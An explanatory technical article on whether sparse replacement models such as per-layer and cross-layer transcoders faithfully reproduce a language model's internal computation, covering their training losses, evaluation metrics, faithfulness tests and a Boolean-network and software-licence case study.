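# Training objectives and constraints for mechanistically faithful replacement models

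## What is a replacement model, and what does its training reward?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which sparse, more readable approximations replace some components, usually the MLP layers described below. Because the original components are hard to read, researchers trace the steps the copy takes to reach an output and treat them as a description of the original. This inference holds only if the copy is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it computes its outputs by the same steps as the original and so responds to changes in the same way. The standard training method does not enforce this, but researchers have proposed changes to the training objective and the architecture that might.

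### The network and its layers

A transformer language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the sublayer outputs so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that components read from it and write to it.

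Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret the computation neuron by neuron. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

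The first widely used answer was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide layer that learns to rebuild a vector of activations from a small number of active features. A feature is one unit of such a layer, with an encoder direction that determines when and how strongly it is active and a decoder direction that it adds to the layer's output. SAEs describe what the stream contains at one point, but it is hard to use them to trace how an MLP gets from one set of features to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature on one input. An experiment on that input does not show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to have it. The connection between the two features changes from input to input because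 it runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

### Transcoders, per layer and across layers

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore developed the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. For an input $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where the entries of $z$ are the activations of the features, the rows of $W_{enc}$ are their encoder directions and the columns of $W_{dec}$ their decoder directions. Training minimises $\|MLP(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The left-hand term is the squared error of the prediction. The other is the sum of the activations, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

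This gives a simple rule for how features interact. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the input. Transcoder features also seem about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

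The simplest way to replace all the MLPs in a network is to train a separate transcoder for each. The features of such a per-layer transcoder (PLT) write only to the output of the layer they read from, and the resulting circuits tend to be long. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a seven-step path in the PLT version, all Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Their alternative, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), is a set of transcoders trained together, in which a feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. With the CLT, the seven steps collapsed into features at layer 1.

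Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, $y^\ell$ for the true output of its MLP and $a^\ell$ for the feature activations there. A CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU passes a value on if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sum in the right-hand equation is what sets the CLT apart: the prediction for layer 10 adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, each through its own decoder matrix. Training minimises the sum of two losses,

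$$L_{MSE} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end and $c$ is a constant. The hyperbolic tangent rises steeply from zero and then levels off at one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Multiplying by the decoder's length closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder to compensate.

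### Four measurements

Researchers score such a model using L0, the average number of features active on a token, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an MLP outputs a single number, with the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 on four tokens, and a transcoder predicts 1, 0, 4 and 3, using 1, 0, 2 and 1 active features. L0 is then 4/4 = 1. The squared errors average 0.5 and the variance is 4, so the FVU is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

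KL divergence is computed at the network's output. It measures how far the replacement's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and it is zero when they are identical. If the original gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

The replacement score comes from an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP output that the features did not reconstruct. The influences arriving at each node are scaled to sum to one, and the weight of a path is the product of the influences along it. The score is the total weight of the paths from input tokens to output that pass only through features. If the output receives 70% of its influence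 from one feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature receives 80% from the input tokens and 20% from another error node, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FVU of about 27% and a replacement score of 0.617 on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with 360 features active per token in total across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier reached an error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 on their small 18-layer model, and 21.7% at an L0 of 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Running these replacements without help from the original model is harder because errors compound from layer to layer. The best CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts.

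A replacement model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors describe finetuning a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and FVU hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and added a small learned correction. This gave better KL divergence than transcoders but worse FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the network's behaviour.

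### Why the loss is indifferent to mechanism

The CLT's loss depends on the original network only through the vector $x^\ell$ that each MLP receives and the vector $y^\ell$ that it returns, not on how the MLP computes one from the other. Two replacements that give the same outputs on the training text therefore have the same squared error, even if they compute those outputs differently. Only the sparsity penalty separates them, so the one with fewer active features has the lower loss.

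Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the network computes "Texas" in an early MLP, then uses it to compute "Austin" in a later one. A faithful CLT needs a feature for each step. Another CLT could use a single early feature, active when the prompt mentions Dallas and asks for a capital, that writes "Texas" to the early layer and "Austin" directly to the later one. Both CLTs reconstruct both layers, but training penalizes the shortcut less because it uses one active feature with a somewhat longer decoder vector instead of two active features. The two CLTs can be told apart only by intervening on the computation. If "Texas" were replaced with "California" partway through, the original network would go on to compute "Sacramento", while the shortcut would still write "Austin".

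*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so two mechanisms that always give the same tested outputs count as equally faithful. This seems right about the training loss, but less fair to how researchers use the trained models. Ameisen and colleagues define faithfulness by the response to perturbations and test for it after training. They also concede that a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. To study single prompts, they add the missing errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns, which makes every activation and output match the original exactly. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it cannot be evidence of a shared mechanism. Better reconstruction did not guarantee better faithfulness either, since their largest feature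 dictionaries responded to some perturbations slightly less like the original than smaller ones did.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, that optimising the replacement score directly gave unstable and noisy results. They treat reconstruction error as a proxy for the score. Even stable training on the score would probably not help the replacement model match the original model's mechanism. Skipping a step shortens the path and leaves fewer points where error nodes can add influence, so it may well raise the score.

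### From representation to computation

Mechanistic faithfulness was much less of a concern with SAEs. Their features describe an existing vector, and if they are readable and add up to that vector, they are a valid account of what it contains. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah (2025) argues that the field underrated how much changed when it adopted transcoders in 2024, because it went from modelling representation to modelling computation. A model of a computation can have readable features and low error on its training data and still compute its answers differently from the original. It may then generalise differently on unfamiliar inputs, where we would most want to rely on the explanation.

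Olah also points to the limited room a transcoder has to learn a different method as a partial safeguard. The transcoder starts from the network's true activations and applies one nonlinearity before training compares its output with the network's. By analogy, many procedures will sort a list, but a program that has to match another's memory after every operation is probably running the same procedure.

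The safeguard is weaker for a CLT than this suggests. Each feature still contains only one nonlinearity, but a feature that reads at layer 1 and writes at layer 20 can replace in one step everything the original model computed across those layers. Ameisen and colleagues hope that varied training data, and requiring the CLT to reconstruct every layer's output, will keep its mechanisms close to the original's. However, the Dallas shortcut meets the reconstruction requirement and is still the wrong mechanism.

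The CLT's fault is skipped computation, in which an early feature writes a later result directly and the intermediate step disappears from the replacement. Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a small Boolean network whose true steps they knew. The Copenhagen prompt may be a milder case, because the PLT graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other and the CLT graph does not.

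Datapoint features can arise even within a single layer. A datapoint feature recognises one repeated training input and outputs the answer to it, although the original has no such mechanism. Olah produced them in a transcoder for the absolute-value function and identified two necessary conditions, a repeated input in the training data and a penalty that favours sparse activations. One memorised feature then does the work of several general ones at a lower price. (Real networks do memorise some inputs, and a feature that copies real memorisation is faithful.)

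### What a remedy can cost

Changing the loss or architecture to discourage these failures may make the replacement worse in other respects, including reconstruction. Whatever the features fail to reconstruct goes into error nodes, where tracing stops. On one disguised request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found almost nothing but error nodes over the text of the request, and could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Reducing sparsity can improve reconstruction, but Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features lowers FVU by only about 9%. A remedy that raises FVU by a tenth would therefore need roughly twice as many active features to offset the increase.

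Interpretability is harder to measure. It depends on whether a person can tell what each feature responds to and on how much of a graph they have to read. In the example graphs that Ameisen and colleagues compare, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A fix that restores skipped steps will lengthen paths again, but some of the added steps are ones the network actually computes.

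CLTs also take more compute to train. A CLT needs a decoder matrix for every pair of a source layer and a layer at or above it, so a 36-layer model requires 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight H100s. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster, mostly by splitting the decoder across GPUs in a way that reduced memory traffic and communication, but also by decoding only the active features. They still cite the compute required as their reason for not training anything larger.

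## How could one tell that a remedy worked?

The usual scores cannot show whether a remedy worked, because training minimises reconstruction error and the Dallas shortcut keeps that error low even on fresh text. The same problem arises with every remedy, because once a quantity is part of the training loss, a good value for it is no longer independent evidence about the mechanism.

Matching outputs are also easy to overinterpret. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes and reports no "extractive" circuits in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters). It concludes that a poor decomposition cannot explain their absence, because the replacement for that model agreed with the original's most likely token 98.7% of the time. But a replacement with that level of agreement could still lack circuits that the original model has, so the figure does not rule out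 a poor decomposition.

Another fault of the replacement score is that skipping steps can raise it. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for PLTs. The two hardly differ on completeness (0.80 and 0.78), a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for every node whose inputs come from features rather than errors. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. If each step loses a fifth of the influence to error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64% of it and a four-step path keeps 41%.

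Olah separates two complaints about transcoders. One is that a transcoder may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't capture the network's true mechanism. The other is that it may capture the mechanism in a way that is more complicated than necessary. For example, a network might represent a quantity along a smooth curve, while the transcoder approximates the curve with many separate features. Olah treats this second kind of failure as making the network harder to understand, whereas unfaithfulness undermines the reason for doing the work at all. Some cases are hard to classify as one or the other. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues object that transcoders break addition into lookup-table features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". They call this description accurate in some sense, but think it misses the structure the model uses.

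### Pushing both models and comparing the results

The most direct test of faithfulness is to disturb the original and replacement models in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues start from the error-corrected replacement, which matches the original exactly on the prompt, and freeze attention in both models. They then make a change at one token by adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream, adding a random direction, or altering a feature further upstream. At each later layer, they subtract the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get the net effect in each model, then compare the two.

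One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. As the discrepancies compounded, the direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size became badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. Part of this error may be unrelated to the features. Transformers rescale the stream before each sublayer, but the replacement in this test holds the scaling factors fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the sizes diverge so much.

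If skipped computation were the main source of error in this test, PLTs should have done clearly better than CLTs, but they did not. The cosines were broadly similar, and although PLTs had lower squared error after one layer, errors in the largest PLTs then accumulated slightly faster. CLTs may still skip computation, because whether the test can detect it depends on which feature is perturbed. Suppressing the "Dallas" feature removes "Austin" from both the original model and the shortcut. The original loses "Austin" because "Texas" is gone, while the shortcut loses it because the "Dallas" feature wrote both. The two behave differently only when "Texas" itself is perturbed after the early layer has written it. An average over thousands of perturbations could therefore hide both the skipped computation and any improvement from fixing it.

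In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, but some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another depends only on fixed weights. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, so only the effect on C tests the graph.

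Such knock-on effects are awkward to measure in a CLT because its features write to many layers. Adding a feature's decoder vector at every layer risks counting its effect twice, since layer 3 of the original model may already be responding to the addition at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a range of layers, which overwrites at least some of the knock-on effects within that range.

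Steering experiments, which change a few features to see whether the output changes as expected, are a looser version of the same test. Ameisen and colleagues usually steer whole groups of features, try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, so they have to use negative multiples of the original activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that these experiments change the transcoder's features but measure the effect on the original model's output. If swapping "Texas" for "California" yields "Sacramento", the original model evidently uses that direction. Only the paired comparison tests whether the replacement gets to "Sacramento" in the same way.

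The experimenter's choices can also decide the result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models and open CLTs to re-examine the claim that a language model plans its rhymes ahead. Searching for features by their decoder directions found features close to the point where the word is written, while tracing attribution found planning features, and the two sets led to different conclusions under the same interventions. The result also depended on the scoring, which counted a line as redirected if it ended in the injected rhyme group. Steering tended to put the injected word at the start of the line, so a line that merely repeated the word at the end counted as a success. Controlling for this reversed the sign of the effect.

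### Very small pushes

For a single layer, there is a way to test every direction at once. If the pushes are small enough, the layer's response is given by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives saying how each output changes when each input changes slightly. Lindsey and colleagues flatten the Jacobians of the original layer and its replacement into long vectors, take the cosine similarity and average it over inputs:

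$$\text{Jacobian cosine} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\langle J_{MLP}(x),\, J_{TC}(x)\rangle}{\|J_{MLP}(x)\|\;\|J_{TC}(x)\|}\right].$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. Each norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum, over its active features, of the outer product of each feature's decoder and encoder directions.

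Comparing Jacobians can reveal differences that reconstruction error misses. For example, a replacement for the absolute-value function on three numbers might use a datapoint feature that activates on the input (1, 1, 1) and outputs (1, 1, 1). Its reconstruction at that input is perfect. In the original function, raising any one input by 0.01 raises only the matching output, by the same amount, so the Jacobian there is the identity matrix. The datapoint feature responds to the sum of the inputs, so the same change raises all three outputs equally, and every entry of its Jacobian is the same. The cosine between the two matrices is 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58.

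Shabalin and Piotrowski apply the measure to 64 text sequences of 128 tokens, dropping the first three positions of each. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features dominated the cosine until they corrected for the scaling that some Gemma models apply after the MLP. A high score can therefore reflect a good match in very few directions. Ordinary transcoders scored low, around 0.3 at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, but it is unclear what a faithful transcoder should score. Olah argues that a perfect match may not be desirable. In a network in superposition, the neurons that carry one active feature also carry parts of others, and these leave small traces in the Jacobian that a good replacement need not copy.

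The measure also ignores size, so doubling every derivative in the replacement leaves the cosine unchanged. Yet in the tests with larger perturbations, the worst errors were in size. A tiny perturbation will also rarely push an inactive feature over its threshold, while replacing "Texas" with "California" has to activate new features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only first-order faithfulness, not faithfulness under interventions. Comparing one layer at a time is also poorly suited to finding a missing step between layers.

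Matching Jacobians is itself one of the proposed remedies, and using it to test a transcoder trained that way is seriously circular. Olah describes how training could correct a transcoder's derivatives without changing its mechanism, by analogy with a known problem in research on adversarial attacks. A feature with large weights and a strongly negative bias can be barely active, so that it adds almost nothing to the output or to an activation-based sparsity penalty, and still add a large term to the Jacobian. Testing on new text would not expose such features if they also corrected the derivatives there. Larger perturbations might, since the steep weights would make the features' activations change sharply. A penalty closer to a count of active features discourages such features, but a transcoder trained on Jacobians still needs some other test.

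### Cutting the handoff between two layers

Lange and colleagues propose an experiment aimed specifically at skipped steps. Two different situations can look the same in a CLT graph. In one, several consecutive layers act like one large MLP, each adding its share of the same feature without relying on the others, so a single feature that writes to all of them is a fair description. In the other, one layer computes an intermediate result that the next layer reads and turns into something else, so a single feature leaves out a real step.

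One can test whether two layers work in parallel or in sequence by subtracting the early layer's contribution from the later layer's input, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably working in parallel; if it fails, the later layer depended on the early layer's result. Deleting a neuron from one of the layers would not distinguish the two cases, because the output may suffer in both.

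The Boolean network of Lange and colleagues makes it easy to check whether a remedy worked. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes whether each pair differs, the second computes whether both pairs do, and every value has its own direction in the residual stream. If the first layer's results are removed from the second layer's input, the network no longer computes the right answer, so a CLT that shows no active features in the second layer has the mechanism wrong.

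Lange and colleagues report this ablation only for the Boolean network. In a language model, the experimenter has to know which direction to hide, and hiding it may damage other features because of superposition. Inactive components may also compensate, so that the behaviour survives even though the original model did use the step. Amplification, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, creates the opposite difficulty. A layer that reads "Copenhagen" and writes more "Copenhagen" does depend on the earlier layer, so hiding the earlier layer's result from it weakens the output even though the later layer adds no new concept. Lange and colleagues suggest also checking the directions, and counting the earlier result as a distinct step if the later layer's output is largely orthogonal to what it read.

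### Unfamiliar inputs

A replacement that has learned a different function should eventually produce different outputs from the original on inputs unlike its training data. The Boolean network shows how this might work. Its first-layer neurons compute ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same for c and d. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If a is 3, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the first layer returns 3, 0, 0 and 0. The network then outputs 2, which is above the value for "true", although c and d are equal. A faithful replacement should make the same mistake, but one that had learned a lookup table for the sixteen permitted inputs need not.

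A commenter on the work of Lange and colleagues suggested comparing CLTs and PLTs on non-binary inputs of this kind, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs. One of the team agreed that the test would be interesting but thought faithfulness was the stronger requirement. For example, if one program multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught in school, they always give the same output, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

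The reply seems right as a matter of definition, but the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. Changing a partial sum halfway through would quickly distinguish the two programs, and the changed sum is also an unfamiliar input to the later steps, though not to the whole program. The commenter's standard is nearly as strict as the reply's if unfamiliar cases include altered internal states. If only new prompts count, replacements that mispredict the effect of editing the model would pass.

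In language models, this test has another weakness. A replacement can fail on a strange prompt only because it lacks features for it, as in the disguised malware request, where nearly everything fell into error nodes. Such a failure shows that the replacement is unreliable on that prompt, but not that it uses the wrong mechanism on others.

### Training again from another seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski use a test that needs no intervention. They train two transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights. For each feature in one, they look for a feature in the other whose encoder and decoder directions both match it with a cosine above 0.7. A feature without a match may be an accident of the starting weights, so a match makes it more likely that the feature reflects something in the network.

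This is useful for finding arbitrary features, but it cannot rule out systematic errors, because both runs use the same data and loss. If a repeated input makes a datapoint feature worthwhile in one run, it does so in the other, and both runs have the same incentive to skip steps. Recurring features might also reflect regularities in the activations that the network never uses. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a similar worry, that some methods find "features of the activations, not features of the model", although it counts transcoders among the methods that use more information about the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves found that many recurring features in JumpReLU transcoders matched no neuron, and could not explain these features.

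A feature's failure to recur across runs is also ambiguous, because two runs might divide the same smooth curve into different sets of features. That would be a failure of simplicity, not necessarily of faithfulness. Recurrence is also a poor test of remedies that start every feature from one of the network's own neurons, since two runs with nearly the same starting directions are likely to end up with similar features whether or not those features are faithful.

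### A stricter standard

All these tests compare activations, outputs or learned directions. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has proposed a criterion based on the original network's weights. For every intervention on the decomposition, such as removing one component, some change to those weights must have the same effect. If a network consists of mechanisms A, B and C, one setting of its weights must leave only A and B working, another must leave only C, and so on for every combination. The criterion does not require the separate mechanisms' weights to add up to the original network's weights, which would be a stricter condition.

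Suppose a layer multiplies every two-dimensional vector by five. A sparse decomposition could use a separate component for each of many input directions and predict every output correctly. But a 2×2 matrix's effect on any two independent directions determines its effect on all the others, so no change to the matrix could switch off one component and leave the rest alone. This makes the decomposition unfaithful. By the same standard, the lookup-table account of addition may be unfaithful too, and not just inelegant, if no edit to the network could remove "6 + 9" without changing neighbouring entries.

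The criterion is demanding because it only allows interventions on weights. If interventions on activations counted, every decomposition would pass, because one can always compute the output of the altered decomposition and paste it into the original network. Transcoders probably cannot meet the criterion in general, since their training does not favor components that could be removed one at a time from the original weights.

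Methods that decompose the weights directly have a better chance. *interpreting lm parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents. It tests whether the model's outputs are preserved when an adversary chooses which subcomponents to ablate, whereas earlier work chose them at random. The adversarial test is much harder to pass by luck, because random choices may never hit the combination that exposes a false decomposition. Goodfire also sees a practical reason to decompose the weights, which is that when a decomposition has a different form from the model, it is difficult to work out which parameter edit would produce a desired change in behaviour.

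## Does restricting each feature to its own layer bring back skipped steps?

The most direct remedy for skipped computation is to use a per-layer transcoder (PLT), in which a feature can write only to the output of the MLP whose input it reads. A feature at layer 1 therefore cannot put "Austin" into the output of layer 20. PLTs came before CLTs, so this remedy means returning to the older design and giving up what CLTs added. Most of the evidence that PLTs recover missing steps comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which introduced the Boolean network.

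### The Boolean network, step by step

Lange and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, so we know how it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its four first-layer neurons output e, f, g and h. The first two neurons compare a with b, and the other two compare c with d. The single second-layer neuron outputs i, the answer.

When the two values in a pair differ, one of the pair's two neurons outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. When the values match, both neurons output 0. The sixteen possible inputs therefore fall into three groups.

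| Inputs | Number of inputs | First-layer neurons active | Second-layer neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all sixteen inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly and never activated a second-layer feature. In the version they examined in detail, only eight first-layer features were ever active, about two at a time. Four of them correspond to the four inputs whose answer is "true", and write the correct values to both layers. The other four each detect that one of the pairs is equal, and cancel the unwanted contributions of the first four. Together, the eight features work as a lookup table from the inputs to all the outputs. A graph drawn from this CLT would show a, b, c and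 d determining i directly, with e, f, g and h as by-products.

A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but it recovered the second step. Its second-layer encoder had nonzero weights only on the directions for e, f, g and h, and its second-layer features were active only when the answer was "true". The PLT needs active features in this layer because features in other layers cannot write to the second MLP's output. Without them, it would predict the same value for i on every input, while the true value is 1 on four inputs and 0 on twelve. The best constant prediction, 0.25, explains none of the variance.

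It is less clear that sparsity alone drove the CLT to its solution. A faithful CLT could copy the five neurons. The table shows that an average of 1.25 of them are active on each input, fewer than the two or so active features in the CLT that Lange and colleagues examined. This comparison assumes that a constant term supplies the output when no feature is active. But the sparsest solution is a shortcut. Twelve first-layer features could each recognise one of the inputs in the first two rows of the table and write the right values to both layers. For example, a feature that computes a − b + c − d with a threshold of 3 is active only on (1, −1, 1, −1). This lookup table has an L0 of 12/16, or 0.75. So minimising the number of active features does favour skipping the second step here, even if training found a less sparse way to do it.

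Lookup tables may also be more practical for this network than they usually are. Lange and colleagues point out that sixteen possible inputs are easy to enumerate, and that shortcuts of this kind may be infeasible in higher dimensions. With 40 binary inputs instead of four, there would be about a trillion combinations. But a CLT for a language model only needs to cover the combinations common enough in its training text to affect the loss. Its sparsity penalty also depends on the features active on each token, not the total number in its dictionary, so a large table adds little to the penalty if each entry is rarely active.

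### Where the features sit in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs skip steps in real language models, early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues tested this first on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with CLTs and PLTs trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Each had 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. They trained the PLTs for all layers together on a summed loss, as with a CLT, so that the training procedure would not explain any difference. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse. In the PLTs, the number of active features was similar at every layer.

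The matched design makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from GPT-2's activations alone, but the pattern may not hold for all CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues report that in their training the number of active features generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The two groups used different methods to enforce sparsity, which may explain the disagreement.

The second test looked at influence on the output. Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, using an existing CLT and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They describe a set of 60 prompts, divided equally between memorised passages, prompts written for the purpose and random sentences from the internet, although the caption to their results gives the number as 45. For each depth $n$ they computed the share of the positive contributions to the most likely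 next token that came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{j \in E_\ell} w_j},$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features at layer $\ell$ and $w_j$ is the weight of edge $j$. With the PLTs this share grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

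Some concentration in early layers would appear even in a perfectly faithful CLT. Suppose that seven layers work in parallel and each adds one unit of support for the same answer. PLTs would attribute one unit to each layer, while a CLT could represent all seven with a single feature and attribute everything to the layer where that feature reads. Both descriptions would be fair. The same reasoning applies to the L0 result, since a CLT counts a persistent feature once, at the layer where it starts. But this doesn't easily explain the size of the jump in Gemma. If almost nothing comes from features at layers 2 to 25, then either the model computes very little new in those layers, or the CLT has moved later computation into earlier layers. The second possibility seems more likely, but the Gemma CLT and PLTs were separate projects, so differences in training could also have contributed.

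### Two accounts of a software licence

Lange and colleagues then looked for a case where the choice of replacement changes what a researcher would conclude. The MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code repositories, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer features combine to produce this prediction. One group promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". The verb features draw on the verbs in the list and on the software or legal context. The "sell" features draw on a larger circuit that recognises the "and/or" construction and, separately, the licensing context. Tokens specific to the licence also have direct connections,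 which may carry the memorised part of the prediction. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of English and adds a small correction for the exact text.

The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes "sell", and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense verb features. On this account, the model has memorised the passage and looks up the next word without using general grammar.

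They then tested whether the verb features are specific to the licence. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Steering them to −0.7 times their normal activation made the model continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". The features were also active on an invented licence with similar lists, where the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

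This is good evidence that the PLT features describe something general. Absorbing them into a CLT feature for the licence would be justified only if they were active nowhere else, and they are clearly active elsewhere. The evidence is weaker on how the model predicts "sell" in the real licence. The features that Lange and colleagues steered are at layers 22 and 25, close to the output, and they directly promote present-tense verbs. Subtracting them should make such verbs less likely whether or not the model depends on them for this prediction.

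Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The model might really retrieve the licence through a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. A reader of their work suggested that this CLT had simply missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic. They also noted that CLTs do poorly on memorised sequences, which they could not explain. That is hard to reconcile with the CLT's account of the licence, because a direct lookup should be the easiest thing for a CLT to reproduce. The PLT account looks more plausible, but establishing it would require testing the handoff between the relevant layers.

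### What cross-layer features were for

Returning to PLTs brings back a problem that CLTs were designed to solve. In cross-layer superposition, a network spreads a concept over the neurons of several layers. Each PLT covers only one layer, so the transcoder for each of these layers has to learn its own version of the feature. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the graph then has several nodes for what is conceptually one computation.

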